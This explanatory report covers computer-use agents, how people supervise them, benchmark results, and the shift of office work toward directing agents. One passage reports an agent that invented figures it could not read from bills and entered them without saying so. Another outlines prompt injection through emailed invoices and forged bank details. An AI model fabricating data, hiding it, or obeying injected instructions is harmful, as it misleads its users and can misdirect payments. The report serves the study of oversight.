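# Computer-use agents and the human role in supervising AI work

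## What computer-use agents are and how people supervise them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, often along with code and other tools. It works in the programs a person would use for the same job, such as a web browser or an accounting package. Someone describes the job in ordinary language, and the agent opens windows, reads them, clicks and types until it has finished or cannot go on. People supervise the agent by setting its task, watching it, approving its actions and checking its results. Many sources call this oversight.

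Suppose a company buys from 200 suppliers, whose invoices arrive by email as PDF files. The supplier records in its accounting software are out of date, with old addresses, closed bank accounts and wrong payment terms. A clerk asks an agent to open the latest invoice from each supplier and update the 200 records. The job would take about 17 hours by hand, at five minutes a record.

### How an agent works through a task

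The AI model in a computer-use agent receives a picture of the screen and sends back a request for an action, which an ordinary program carries out. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes this program as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions that the model can request, including clicking at a given point, typing text, scrolling, zooming in on small print and taking a screenshot.

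For the clerk's job the loop runs as follows.

1. The program sends the model the clerk's instruction and the list of actions it may request.
2. The model requests a screenshot, and the program takes one and returns it.
3. The model picks the next action from what the picture shows, for example a click on the newest email from the first supplier.
4. The program performs the click and sends back the result, usually as a new screenshot.
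5. The model works out from the new screen what remains to be done and requests another action. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting any action, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Developers set that limit so that a confused agent cannot run up costs for ever.

Current models often request several actions at once, such as clicking on a bank account field, typing the number and taking a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, because each one usually depends on the one before. If the click misses, the number goes into the wrong field. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. For example, accounting software might reject a tax number with a small red message and not save the record. An agent that doesn't check would treat the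 record as done and move on to the next supplier, leaving the clerk with outdated information. Anthropic recommends a standing instruction to take a screenshot after each step and check whether the step succeeded.

ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey*, a 2026 review on the website of a machine-learning conference, describes agents that use screenshots but also read a web page's underlying code, or the text labels that operating systems attach to buttons and fields for screen readers. Some agents also write short programs, which OpenAI recommends for jobs that involve loops and conditions. The supplier job repeats the same steps for each of the 200 PDFs, so an agent might extract all the details with a script and use the mouse only if the accounting software offers no other way to enter data.

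If the clerk pasted an invoice into a chatbot, it could list the supplier's details, but the clerk would still have to type them into the accounting software and would have a chance to notice a wrong digit. The agent enters and saves the details itself, so a wrong digit can be saved without anyone seeing it.

Companies have used scripted office automation to change records for decades. A programmer writes down every step in advance, such as opening a form, copying a cell or pressing a button. The script follows those steps quickly and cheaply, but it fails when a supplier puts its bank details on a different page or a software update moves the button. An agent chooses each step from what is on the screen at the time, so it can handle 200 differently designed invoices. But its errors follow a different pattern. A faulty script tends to make the same mistake in every record, so checking the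 first few will expose it. An agent can get 60 suppliers right, misread the next one, and then get another 60 right.

### From a beta feature to a standard ability

Researchers tried to build such agents well before today's language models existed. The ICLR survey explains that they got little further than narrow tasks because they had to train each system's language ability from scratch, and the result was brittle. Booking a flight requires understanding the request and the website, and enough common sense not to buy a $10,000 ticket.

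Anthropic released the first public computer-use agent from a leading AI company on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks because the model had trouble with scrolling and dragging. Anthropic taught the model general computer skills instead of building a separate tool for each task. One example was filling in a form with data from a spreadsheet and the web, which is similar to what the clerk wants.

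OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own web browser, available to US subscribers on its most expensive plan. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the specialised model behind it, which combined the vision of an existing model, GPT-4o, with further training in reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, asked for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and refused banking transactions. It required the user to watch while it worked on email and financial sites. In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT.

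During 2026 computer use stopped being a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March, presented the company's first general-purpose model with computer use built in. By then, scores on standard desktop tests had risen about fivefold since Anthropic's first release. Developers could also now write their own rules for when the model must ask for confirmation, which gave them more control over the safeguards and may have loosened them. By September computer use had become a main selling point. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI touted the new model's skill at using a person's computer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists updating customer records among the tedious tasks the model can take over. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, added computer use to its Copilot assistant in October, partly to reach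 older software that other programs cannot connect to. Google has added it to its Gemini app for Mac, and Anthropic offers it across its range, including the small Haiku models.

### Where people step in

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervised agents and found four forms of supervision, two of which take place before the agent starts work. Much writing on supervision instead pictures a person who watches a machine and reviews what it produced. The study is small, and twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. All of them were experienced users of coding agents, which work mainly through files and commands and much less through a screen. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were weaker and the developers gave them fairly short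 tasks. Still, the four forms carry over easily to the clerk and the 200 suppliers.

**Limits set in advance.** Some developers restricted what an agent could do before giving it any task. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions that he considered his most important asset. Others left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control whatever settings they chose. The clerk, or more likely the company's IT department, could let the agent read one mailbox and edit supplier records but keep it out of the payments screen. Products offer coarse versions of these limits. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes how the user chooses which apps the agent may open. GitHub's Copilot asks before it takes control of an app, and an organisation can switch the feature off.

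Emailed invoices make these limits harder to set. Outsiders write the invoices and can hide instructions to the agent in them, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI therefore tells developers that only the user's direct instructions count as permission, and that emails and PDFs never do. This rule protects the clerk against an invoice containing a line such as "also send us your customer list", but not against a forged invoice that shows a new bank account. The clerk asked the agent to copy bank accounts from invoices, so an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will enter the fraudster's number. Somebody has to decide beforehand that a changed account needs confirmation from a second source, such as a phone call to the supplier.

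**Joint planning.** Developers then worked out a plan with the agent, questioned it, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test one by one. They had learned to do this from failures. One described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then lost track of it hours later and made a different decision elsewhere. The clerk's agent could be inconsistent in the same way. Two invoices from one supplier may give different addresses, or a firm may have changed its name after a merger, and the agent should handle all such cases the same way. Settling the rules first and running a trial on ten records would bring up most of these questions. But the developers said that they often could not tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and that spelling everything out could take more effort than the agent saved.

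Most of the developers hardly monitored the agent while it worked. They glanced at its running commentary, or noticed that a job was taking oddly long. When they did catch a mistake midway, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instruction and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers rarely watched because the tasks were short, so they could wait a few minutes and read the result. That would not explain a lack of watching during a run through 200 suppliers, but users have other reasons to look away. Google's Mac app shows a live preview of every step, but it also runs the agent in a background window so that the user can do something else, and few people will keep doing both for long.

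An approval prompt stops the agent until someone allows or refuses its next action, so a person can watch only the moments that matter. OpenAI's guide sorts actions into three groups. The user must take over for a few, such as the last step of changing a password. The agent must ask at the moment of action before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. For others, such as logging in to a site the user named or uploading a file, permission in the original instruction is enough. OpenAI counts bank details as sensitive and treats typing them into a web form as sharing them. If the accounting software runs in a browser, a clerk who approved that specific use at the start may see no prompts, while a clerk who forgot to mention it could see up to 200. An agent can also fill in a field and press Save within a single batch of actions. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put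 any human confirmation before each action in the batch, because a prompt between batches may arrive after the record has changed.

The developers talked about reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of supervision, and they found it laborious. Code they had not written took longer to read than their own, and they had to reread all of it each time the agent made a correction. How much they checked depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

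Most developers looked for shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four. Developers accepted the work because the agent's plan had looked sound, because the work passed the tests, because a quick skim showed nothing odd, or because they did not know the subject well enough to object. The accounts clerk can take similar shortcuts by trusting the rules agreed at the start, confirming that every bank account number has the right number of digits, scrolling down the list of changes, or assuming that the agent understands foreign tax codes. None of these would reveal a valid account number that belongs to the wrong supplier. Checking each record against its invoice would, but at two minutes a record that takes nearly seven hours, a good part of the time the agent saved.

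### Where the checking goes

The agent saves the clerk time because the clerk doesn't have to watch it, which leaves the question of who checks the work. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this problem the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent becomes more useful as people stop following each step, but its users then depend more heavily on whatever replaces their attention. They write that the labor of verification moves rather than vanishes.

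They trace it to four places. Before the run, someone has to decide what the agent may touch and which actions need approval. During the run, the software has to keep records good enough for someone to notice trouble and intervene. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the result is right and fix it if it isn't. The fourth place, which is easy to overlook, is among people who never saw the agent or agreed to its use. If supplier 140 goes unpaid because its money went to an old account, for example, the supplier has to prove the error to a company whose own staff may not know how the record changed.

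Checking the work later is harder than watching it would have been, because a summary such as "200 records updated" condenses thousands of small steps and can hide the one that went wrong. The agent that did the work often writes the summary too, so the clerk is judging the work by the agent's own account of it.

Shi and DiFranzo would put the approval prompt just before a change that is hard to undo, rather than ask people to approve more actions. The prompt would show which records will change and on what basis. Constant prompts wear people down until they approve without reading, and asking about every click would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The clerk would see a prompt for a changed bank account before the next payment run uses it, but none for corrected postcodes.

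Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to find out how far designers have thought through supervision. What an agent could do was clear in 40 documents. Only 6 clearly described where a person or a rule could stop the agent before a consequential action, 4 clearly described a checker independent of the agent, and 2 clearly described a way to undo damage. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, one person did most of the coding, and, as they acknowledge, public descriptions may leave out controls that exist. The audit therefore supports a fairly modest claim, that people who describe agents in public explain what agents do much better than how to stop them or repair the damage.

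It does not measure how much checking work moves, and the total can change when work moves. The clerk who settles one rule about changed bank accounts has replaced 200 small decisions with one, so the total has probably fallen. The developers interviewed put effort into planning so they could spend less on review later, which gives some support to the idea of a shift. But the less code they wrote themselves, the more effort each check took.

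The work can also move to another AI system instead of another person. Operator already ran alongside a second model that watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. AI approvers go further. They are separate models that allow or refuse an agent's actions in place of the user. The agent that updates the 200 records is getting better at the job, and other AI systems are getting better at finding its mistakes. What happens to the human part of the work as both improve?

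## How often agents need help and how many one person can supervise

The work left for people depends first on how often agents finish jobs without help. Researchers measure this by giving agents a fixed set of tasks on a test computer and checking the resulting files, settings and records. Agents now finish most tasks in tests of short jobs. On jobs that take a person an hour or two, they usually get more than halfway but leave something wrong or undone.

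### Short tasks and long workflows

The best-known test, OSWorld-Verified, consists of 361 small tasks on a Linux computer, such as joining two data files or changing a document's line spacing. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. In July 2025 the best system completed 61% of the tasks, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the test. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, and an agent that wraps extra software around a model at 90.2%.

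People finish about 72% of the tasks, according to XLANG Lab's original study. The group later repaired some 300 faults in the tasks and the scoring, and some of those faults could have lowered a careful person's score. For example, when a task asked for the first two paragraphs of a document to be double-spaced, the scoring program rejected a reasonable way of treating the blank line between them. People might do better on the repaired version. Still, agents have little room left to improve on this test, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes a near-perfect score to mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux.

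XLANG Lab has since built a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim. It follows a tutorial in a PDF, works through an outdated reimbursement site, finds the right amount among messy receipts and traces the order through email and bank records. Partway through, a new email changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can settle only by asking a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of these workflows, compared with 83.5% of the short tasks.

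The workflows average about 27 checkpoints each. According to Epoch AI, the complete score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task. Steel, a company that keeps leaderboards for agents, lists a run of Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 68% but a complete score of 31%.

The clerk's 200 supplier records help explain the gap. An agent that gets each record right 99% of the time will get 198 of them right on average, but a single wrong bank account makes the job incomplete, and the agent will get through all 200 without an error only 13% of the time.

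Scattered slips of this kind can't fully explain the OSWorld 2.0 results, though. If Opus 5 had passed each checkpoint independently with 68% probability, it would almost never have passed all 27. It finished 31% of the tasks because its failures were concentrated in the others. Finished tasks account for 31 of the 68 points in its partial score, so the other 37 come from the 69% of tasks it did not finish, where it passed about 54% of the checkpoints. The average unfinished task was therefore only about half done, which leaves substantial work for whoever takes it over.

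The remainder is getting smaller. The same sum gives 43% for Opus 4.8 and 62% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic changed some tasks and some of the grading for the Fable run, so its figure isn't strictly comparable.

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of the task. The agents clicked, typed and coded well enough, but they dropped constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. On the longest workflows, scores for full completion fell towards zero while scores for partial completion stayed high.

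Newer models do better. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access, and the times come from a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 89.3%, but on a newer version of the test, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5% on that version, about seven points above its score on the older one, so some of the apparent progress probably comes from the change of test. Both companies' announcements give only partial scores, which are less useful than complete scores for deciding whether to rely on an agent.

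A second test of long tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, reports both. It has 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads, passing 46% of tasks with a partial score of 77%. GPT-6 Astra passed 43% with a partial score of 73%. If its listed running time covers one attempt at each task, it took about 39 minutes per task, close to OpenAI's own figure.

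### Work that a client would accept

Programs do most of the scoring in OSWorld, and they can check only what someone listed as a checkpoint. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to how a client judges work, which is as a whole. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the Upwork marketplace had already completed, in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work passes.

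When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent satisfied the evaluators on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 raised this to 16.1% in July 2026, as Clark (2026) reported at the time in *Import AI 464*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts that figure at 15.8%. Anthropic's figure four months later was 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

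The failures can be hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and untextured. Someone had to open the model in the right program to find this out. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to save human evaluators work. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. The center suspects that the judge, like the agents it judged, was weak at operating professional software.

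On the index, agents' success rates do not fall on projects that take professionals longer, whereas complete scores on OSWorld 2.0 fall sharply on long workflows. Scoring probably explains much of the difference. In OSWorld 2.0, one mistake can make the whole task incomplete, and a longer workflow has more places to make one. On the index, an evaluator looking at a logo or a video can accept a small flaw.

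### When delegating makes a person slower

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agent systems on the same 16 tasks. On tasks that both completed, the agents needed 88.3% less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for only two of the agents, which averaged $0.94 and $2.39 per task.

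But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent could not read the figures in pictures of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in the spreadsheet without mentioning it. These agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and their success rates are now out of date.

The finding about the freelancers may stay relevant longer. Wang and colleagues let them use any tools they liked, and about a quarter used AI. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower because they spent so long checking and debugging the results. Going by the study's percentages, only about three people did this, and they tended to know less about the task beforehand, so the 17.7% is weak evidence about people in general. But it is an example of delegation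 taking more time than it saved.

### How many agents one person can run

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep working at once. The idea comes from robotics research in the early 2000s, when Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, studied how many robots one operator could handle. They considered how long a robot could work usefully without the operator's attention and how long the operator then needed to get it going again.

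Suppose an agent runs alone for 40 minutes and then needs 8 minutes of a person's time. One cycle lasts 48 minutes. The person is busy with this agent for 8 of them and can spend the other 40 on other agents, each of which also needs 8. Six agents fill the 48 minutes exactly. In general:

fan-out = (time the agent runs alone + human time per task) / human time per task

The 40 minutes is GPT-6 Astra's time on OSWorld 2.0. The 8 minutes is an assumption of three minutes to write the instruction and five to check the result, and it holds only if every run succeeds.

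Now suppose that 69% of runs need a repair, the share of tasks that Opus 5 left unfinished, and that each repair takes 30 minutes. Repairs add 0.69 × 30 = 20.7 minutes to the average task, so human time rises to 28.7 minutes and fan-out falls to (40 + 28.7) / 28.7, or about 2.4. This estimate combines one model's speed with another's failure rate, but using GPT-6 Astra's own results on Agents' Last Exam for both, 39 minutes and 57% failures, gives 2.6.

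The table compares several assumptions for a task that takes 96 minutes by hand, with an agent that always runs for 40 minutes.

| Assumption | Human minutes per task | Fan-out | Tasks in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does the task by hand | 96 | none | 5 |
| Every run succeeds | 8 | 6 | 60 |
| 10% of runs need a 30-minute repair | 11 | 4.6 | 44 |
| 69% of runs need a 30-minute repair | 28.7 | 2.4 | 17 |
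| The same, but checking takes 27 minutes instead of 5 | 50.7 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 69% of runs fail and the person redoes them by hand | 74.2 | 1.5 | 6 |

Delegation saves time when the human time per task is less than the time the job takes by hand. This holds for every row with an agent, including the last, where the person discards two runs in three. A failed run takes only 8 minutes of the person's time and a successful one saves 96, so delegation saves time overall if the agent succeeds more than once in twelve tries.

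That looks too good, because a five-minute check spread over 27 checkpoints allows only 11 seconds for each. With a minute for each, as in the fifth row, the day's output drops from 17 tasks to 9. The calculation also assumes that the person notices every failed run, but people often miss errors. The table leaves out the harm from missed errors, which in the accounts department may mean a supplier loses a month's income.

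Delegating to an agent saves time mainly on long tasks. If instructing and checking the agent takes 8 minutes, delegating a two-minute task from OSWorld-Verified loses time even when the agent never fails. The clerk avoids this by giving one instruction for 200 five-minute records.

An agent must also save more money than it costs to run. Steel records that XLANG Lab's test of Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $3,870, or $36 for each of the 108 tasks, and the model completed 13.9% of them. If each repair took 30 minutes, a person would save about 62 minutes per task, worth $31 at $30 an hour, so the company would lose money. A later agent from Simular cost $15.70 per task and completed 28%. On the same assumptions, it would save $33 of the person's time per task. These estimates also exclude the cost of missed errors.

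A higher fan-out does not always mean that a person finishes more work. GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes per task, so at 28.7 minutes of human time per task, one person could keep 3.6 copies of it busy, compared with 2.4 copies of the faster GPT-6 Astra. The person would finish 17 tasks a day with either model, because the human time per task sets the limit. Fan-out is only the number of agents needed to reach that limit. Some firms now report how many agents each engineer runs, but those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the engineer's time each finished job takes. They may soon be even less informative. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, in which case a person might deal with one lead agent and never speak to the others.

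### What driverless taxis reveal about the formula

In office work, agents need attention at uneven intervals and people lose time switching between them, but the formula assumes otherwise. Suppose a person needs three minutes to recall the task each time they return to it, once to answer a question midway and once to check the result. The 8 minutes become 14, and the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.9.

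Uneven timing also reduces output. If the running times and the human times vary widely at random around averages of 40 and 8 minutes, a standard queueing calculation for six agents gives an average wait of about 11 minutes when an agent needs the person. The person is still idle for about a fifth of the day, because sometimes no agent needs anything. Together they finish about 6 tasks an hour instead of the 7.5 the formula gives.

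Driverless taxi companies have been dealing with this for years. When a car's software cannot make sense of a situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who answers it or suggests a path. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive of General Motors' taxi company Cruise, wrote that assistants were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time. By the formula, one assistant could look after 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise told CNBC that it had about one for every 15 to 20.

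The likely reason is that a car waiting for an answer may be blocking a street. The company has to answer within seconds, so it needs spare assistants for when several cars need help at once. Assistants were also only part of the staff. The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car, so a ratio that counts only the people who answer requests can understate the staff needed.

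Waymo, the largest American operator, needs fewer assistants per car. It told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, or somewhat fewer if parked and charging cars are excluded. Requests are not always evenly spaced, however. During a power cut in San Francisco two months earlier, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and many asked an assistant to confirm before they crossed. Waymo said that the requests had piled up and that late answers had added to the congestion.

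Office agents can also need help at the same time. If six of them use the same accounting package and its login expires, all six stop together. But an agent waiting at a login page doesn't block traffic, and it costs almost nothing while it waits. An office can therefore run more agents than the formula allows and let them queue for help, which keeps the supervisor busy but slows the results. A taxi company has to keep some people idle so that stopped cars get help quickly.

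Newer agents also make waiting less of a problem. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits only for consequential decisions. This reduces interruptions, though someone presumably has to spend some of the saved time checking the assumptions at the end.

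### Checking part of the work

In every row of the table, the person checks every run. If the agent could flag doubtful results, the person could check those and accept the rest. This would reduce human time per task even if the agent became no more accurate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much checking an agent needs before a company can use it.

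Their example is clinical audit. An agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is. Answers above a certain level of confidence go straight through, and the others go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

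The researchers set a reliability target and look for the confidence level that meets it with the least review. They then fix that level and test it on cases they have not used yet. To pass, the average result must exceed the target by a statistical margin.

Chatrath and colleagues measured what share of answers a clinician would need to review for each of 16 agent systems to reach 76% accuracy on 750 cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, so they would look the same on an ordinary leaderboard. But GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its answers to reach the target, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would therefore take up a third more of the clinicians' time, probably because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong.

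Both shares are surprisingly high for a gain of three or four points. A clinician who never made a mistake could lift GPT-5.4 to 76% by reviewing 12% of its answers, picked at random. The shares are higher than that because the method allows for reviewer errors and adds a statistical margin. A target of 76% is also low, since it leaves nearly one answer in four wrong. To reach 95%, the same clinician, again choosing at random, would have to review 82% of the answers. A company that wants high reliability from an agent with 73% accuracy will have to check most of its work, unless the agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well.

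The share of cases that clinicians review also understates their effort, because the answers an agent is unsure of tend to come from harder cases, which probably take a clinician longer too. The study covers only review at the end of a run. If people step in halfway, they change what the agent does next, so researchers have to rerun the agent for each way of supervising it instead of replaying old results.

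The gain could still be large. If the clerk could safely check only 29.6% of the records, they would check 59 instead of 200, which would take two hours instead of nearly seven. This depends on the agent being unsure about the records it got wrong. It may well be unsure about a blurred scan or two different addresses for one firm, but a forged invoice with a clearly printed new account number gives it no reason for doubt.

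## How jobs are shifting from doing tasks to supervising agents

The clearest evidence of how far people have moved from doing work to supervising it comes from programming, because programmers adopted agents before most other office workers and their tools record every instruction and action. For other jobs, the evidence comes mostly from surveys and interviews.

### Who decides what in a programming session

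Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes, runs and repairs software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions, and Claude takes about ten actions in response to each, such as reading a file or running a test.

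An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

For the clerk with 200 supplier records, requiring a phone call when a bank account changes is a planning decision, and choosing between a script and the mouse is an execution decision. A clerk who matched the average user would make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution decisions to the agent. But Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions, so users were handing over some of the manager's work too.

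The percentages make the split look more precise than it is. A simple count gives the choice of which bug to fix first as much weight as the choice to rebuild the whole program. If Claude proposes a plan and the user types "yes", it isn't obvious who decided. The session also doesn't record planning the user did beforehand, so the percentages probably understate the human share of planning.

### Knowing the job

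Anthropic also had Claude rate how expert each user seemed at their task, on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Job titles and programming skill did not count. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a Python script must apply to the accounts and notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

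A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and the record contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Anthropic says a session hit trouble when the record contained evidence of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts. The table compares sessions of the same kind, subject, month and estimated value.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
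|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain from expertise comes between novice and intermediate, and deep expertise adds little more. A clerk who knows the supplier records reasonably well might therefore supervise the agent almost as well as the chief accountant.

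Part of the gap in verified success may come from how Anthropic measured it. Asking Claude to check things raises a user's expertise rating and also produces the passing tests that count as evidence of success. A knowledgeable user could therefore score higher even if the finished work were no better. But partial success does not require such evidence, and novices still failed outright in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% or 9% for the other groups. Expertise probably does have an effect, though a smaller one than the gap in verified success.

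Experts also got more work out of each instruction, about 12 actions compared with 5 for novices. Much of this difference comes from the work they chose. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of task, its value and several other differences, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

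In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success only somewhat more often than everyone else (34% vs. 29%).

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People also supervise differently as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The increase looks like growing trust or carelessness, but experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one instruction and the work that follows it.

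The two findings are consistent because an approval prompt and an interruption can catch the same mistake. Suppose the clerk's agent is about to enter a bank account from the wrong invoice. A clerk who approves each change can refuse this one without stopping the agent, but if the prompts are switched off, the clerk has to notice the wrong name on the screen and press stop. Experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

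There are also simpler explanations. Claude Code used to ask for approval of every action by default, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the setting to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. And if experienced users set longer tasks, each turn gives them more chances to interrupt. If their turns contained about twice as many actions, they would interrupt no more often per action than beginners.

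In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which lets Claude work for longer without manual review, the default on several of its subscription plans. One reason it gave, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was that users approved 97% of prompts anyway. Because of the new default, a high rate of automatic approval is now weaker evidence of what users have chosen.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who publish their code and agreed to share their logs. Claude Code users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. But after about 46% of turns they objected to the result, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it didn't work. Objections were about ten times as common as interruptions, so counting only interruptions misses most of the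 supervision. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also did most of their checking afterwards.

The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Different definitions may explain some of the difference. If the lower figure is typical, users mostly have to notice for themselves when the agent is stuck or guessing.

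SWE-chat also reports that in 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code that the programmer kept. That share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% about eight months later. The programmers in these sessions still supervised the agent, objecting to its work about as often as those who wrote some of the code themselves.

Sessions in which the agent wrote all the code took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 lines kept, compared with 5.5 minutes when the person and the agent both wrote code, and they introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. The projects may have differed, so this does not prove that delegation caused either result. The sample also consists of early adopters, and AI models labelled the objections. Still, freelancers who handed over whole tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues also lost time.

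### What office workers report

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study, and no other field for more than a few percent. The Decoder's article on this finding was headlined *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An agent's mistakes are also unusually easy to catch and undo in programming, because a programmer can run tests and restore yesterday's version if something breaks. An accounts clerk has no such test for bank accounts, and getting a payment back is much harder than restoring a file. Success rates from coding are therefore a poor guide to how well supervising an agent would work in an accounts department.

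Surveys cover more kinds of work, but they rely on people's impressions. Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 office workers in 14 markets. Of these, 47% agreed that AI had shifted their roles toward managing and directing it, 23% were neutral and 30% disagreed. In the same survey, 52% said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output.

In its press release, BCG (2026) described the 47% as people who spend "more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself". It is safer to make the much weaker claim that nearly half of these workers direct AI more than they used to and do less of some of their usual tasks. For example, a bookkeeper who now spends an hour a day instructing an AI system has seen her role shift, but she still spends seven hours on the books.

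Many of the 47% are probably not supervising agents. Only 30% of regular AI users said their company had built agents into its workflows, and 52% of respondents had a limited understanding of what an agent is. Some of the 47% must mean that they write instructions for a chatbot and edit its output.

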